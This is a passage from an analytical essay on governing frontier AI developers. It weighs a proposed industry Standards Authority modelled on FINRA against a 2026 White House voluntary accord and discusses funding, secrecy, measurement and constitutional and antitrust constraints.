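The Standards Authority cannot create such a penalty by itself, because a member facing a large fine could leave. Its members also could not shut a rival out of the market, and trying to would invite an antitrust suit. Only a government can make a review compulsory for everyone, so the difference between the Hassabis plan and the companies' plan matters most here.

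Compulsory review would probably need an act of Congress. In September President Trump still opposed federal legislation on AI safety, and Congress was deadlocked, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Hassabis's voluntary stage could therefore have lasted much longer than he intended.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, a day after Stan reported the authority's name, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and to stop the models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to independent audits and to progress reviews by a committee of independent board members.

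Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Amazon and Microsoft, which both belong to the Forum, did not sign it.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought that only regulation, strong legal liability and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

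In early December the companies agreed on dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

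The dates make it possible to see whether a company has broken a promise, which was rarely possible with the Partnership's tenets. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies set their own internal standards, so two companies could meet every deadline with very different rules. The auditors are also in a weaker position than FINRA's examiners, because each company hires its own and may not rehire one that is too strict.

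### The companies' case

The companies argue that they need a shared referee because each is under pressure to move faster than it would like. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei published detailed proposals within five weeks of one another in mid-2026. All three wanted independent testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous models, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. They disagreed about who should have the last word:

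- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which could block a release from its first day.
- Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight that would start with voluntary reviews.
- Altman wanted an American-led international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

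The Standards Authority, as reported in September, is weaker than any of these. It has no agency to block a release, no federal overseer and no countries to certify. The companies can fairly reply that they asked for more and the government didn't provide it.

They also have a practical complaint about the alternative to a self-regulator. In June the government applied unpublished requirements to their models, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought this improvised approach was working. A standing body with known tests would let a company find out before launch whether its model was acceptable.

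Supporters outside the industry make a similar argument. Lawfare also published an argument for supervised self-regulation to address the collective action problem among AI developers. It cited a poll in which 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to regulate AI safety even if that slowed progress. The poll supports regulation in general, but not industry-run regulation in particular.

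### Who pays the testers?

Nguyen and colleagues thought a body like FINRA could work for AI, but only if its designers first resolved five issues: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. They compared a regulator funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid those agencies to rate their bonds, so an agency that gave low ratings risked losing customers.

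*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that industry money lets a regulator pay market wages, which a government agency usually cannot do. Technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, so a formal process with a defined role for outsiders might reduce their influence. This is a good reply to people who want an ordinary agency instead, but it is a weaker defence of the Standards Authority, which has no announced role for outsiders.

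A self-regulator for frontier AI would also depend more on each member's fees than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so expelling one barely reduces its income. If three companies shared the cost of an AI regulator equally and one left, the regulator would lose a third of its income. Nguyen and colleagues proposed binding contracts that would commit each company to provide money and access to its models for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

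They also wanted to divide the work. People who take no money from AI companies would define what counts as safe. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Independent organisations would do the evaluations, perhaps with RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, alongside a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. A company that disliked a result could not cut the budget of the people who wrote the standard. The drawback is complexity, since several organisations would have to finish their work within a 30-day review.

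Smaller developers worry instead that the leading companies will write rules only they can afford to follow. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would protect most small firms at first, but a firm whose model became good enough to compete with Google's would have to pass tests that Google had helped design.

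### Secrets, allies and unreliable tests

FINRA's examiners look at trading records, but AI testers could discover a new way to attack a country's infrastructure. Nguyen and colleagues warned that a body with early access to every leading model would become a major target for spies. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 were similarly sensitive, and the companies had to handle that information themselves.

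To deal with such findings, Nguyen and colleagues proposed three levels of disclosure. The public would see a general rating, the developer would receive confidential results, and only people with security clearance would see the details of a dangerous capability. They wanted to set these categories before any finding had to be kept secret, because officials tend to classify more when the limits are vague. A small group in the intelligence services could tell the testers about real threats without writing the tests.

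Governments in Europe and Asia may also refuse to accept the judgement of an American body that American companies fund. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and to protect funding for studying effects on matters such as privacy. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, was more hopeful. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he suggested that other countries might trust an independent system more than one that the US government ran alone. Both views may be correct, since foreign governments could trust the body more than a US agency and still refuse to accept its judgement.

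Measurement may be the hardest of the five questions. FINRA's examiners can check whether a broker kept a customer's money in the right account, but no test can yet establish with similar confidence that a model will behave well. OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, got conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra. A body that made one test compulsory could therefore approve a dangerous model or block a safe one.

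Nguyen and colleagues recommended certifying how a company develops and monitors its models instead of certifying one model on one day. They also wanted the body to admit that its early results were provisional. That would be more honest, but it would make penalties harder to justify, because a court or a company's customers might reasonably ask why a provisional result should keep a product off the market.

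### Can a private body have this power?

Frazier saw a serious argument for giving private experts much of the authority over AI safety, because the government has fewer specialists than the companies and writes rules too slowly. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, made the same point about speed, a year after the newspaper published an argument for abolishing FINRA as opaque and unaccountable. But Frazier considered the case incomplete, because self-regulation has recurring failures and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge.

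One such barrier is that a private organisation may generally use government power only if a government agency supervises it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI self-regulator might similarly need a government review before it could keep a model off the market.

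That requirement conflicts with the main reason for delegating the work. If an agency lacks the expertise to test frontier models, it will also have trouble checking whether a private body tested them properly. It could approve whatever the body decided, but a court might not regard that as supervision. The agency would need at least a small group of its own specialists with access to the body's test results.

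The Standards Authority would largely avoid this constitutional problem because it would have no government power to misuse. But it would be more exposed to antitrust law. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange under antitrust law after the exchange made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer's firms without giving the dealer a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the Court let the same exchange fix brokers' commissions because the SEC actively supervised them.

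Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be closer to the exchange's position in 1963. If their authority told members to delay a model or punished a member that refused, a court would have no supervising agency to cite. The companies could reduce that risk by giving the authority only the power to publish standards and collect incident reports, but then it could do little more to stop a release than the Forum can.
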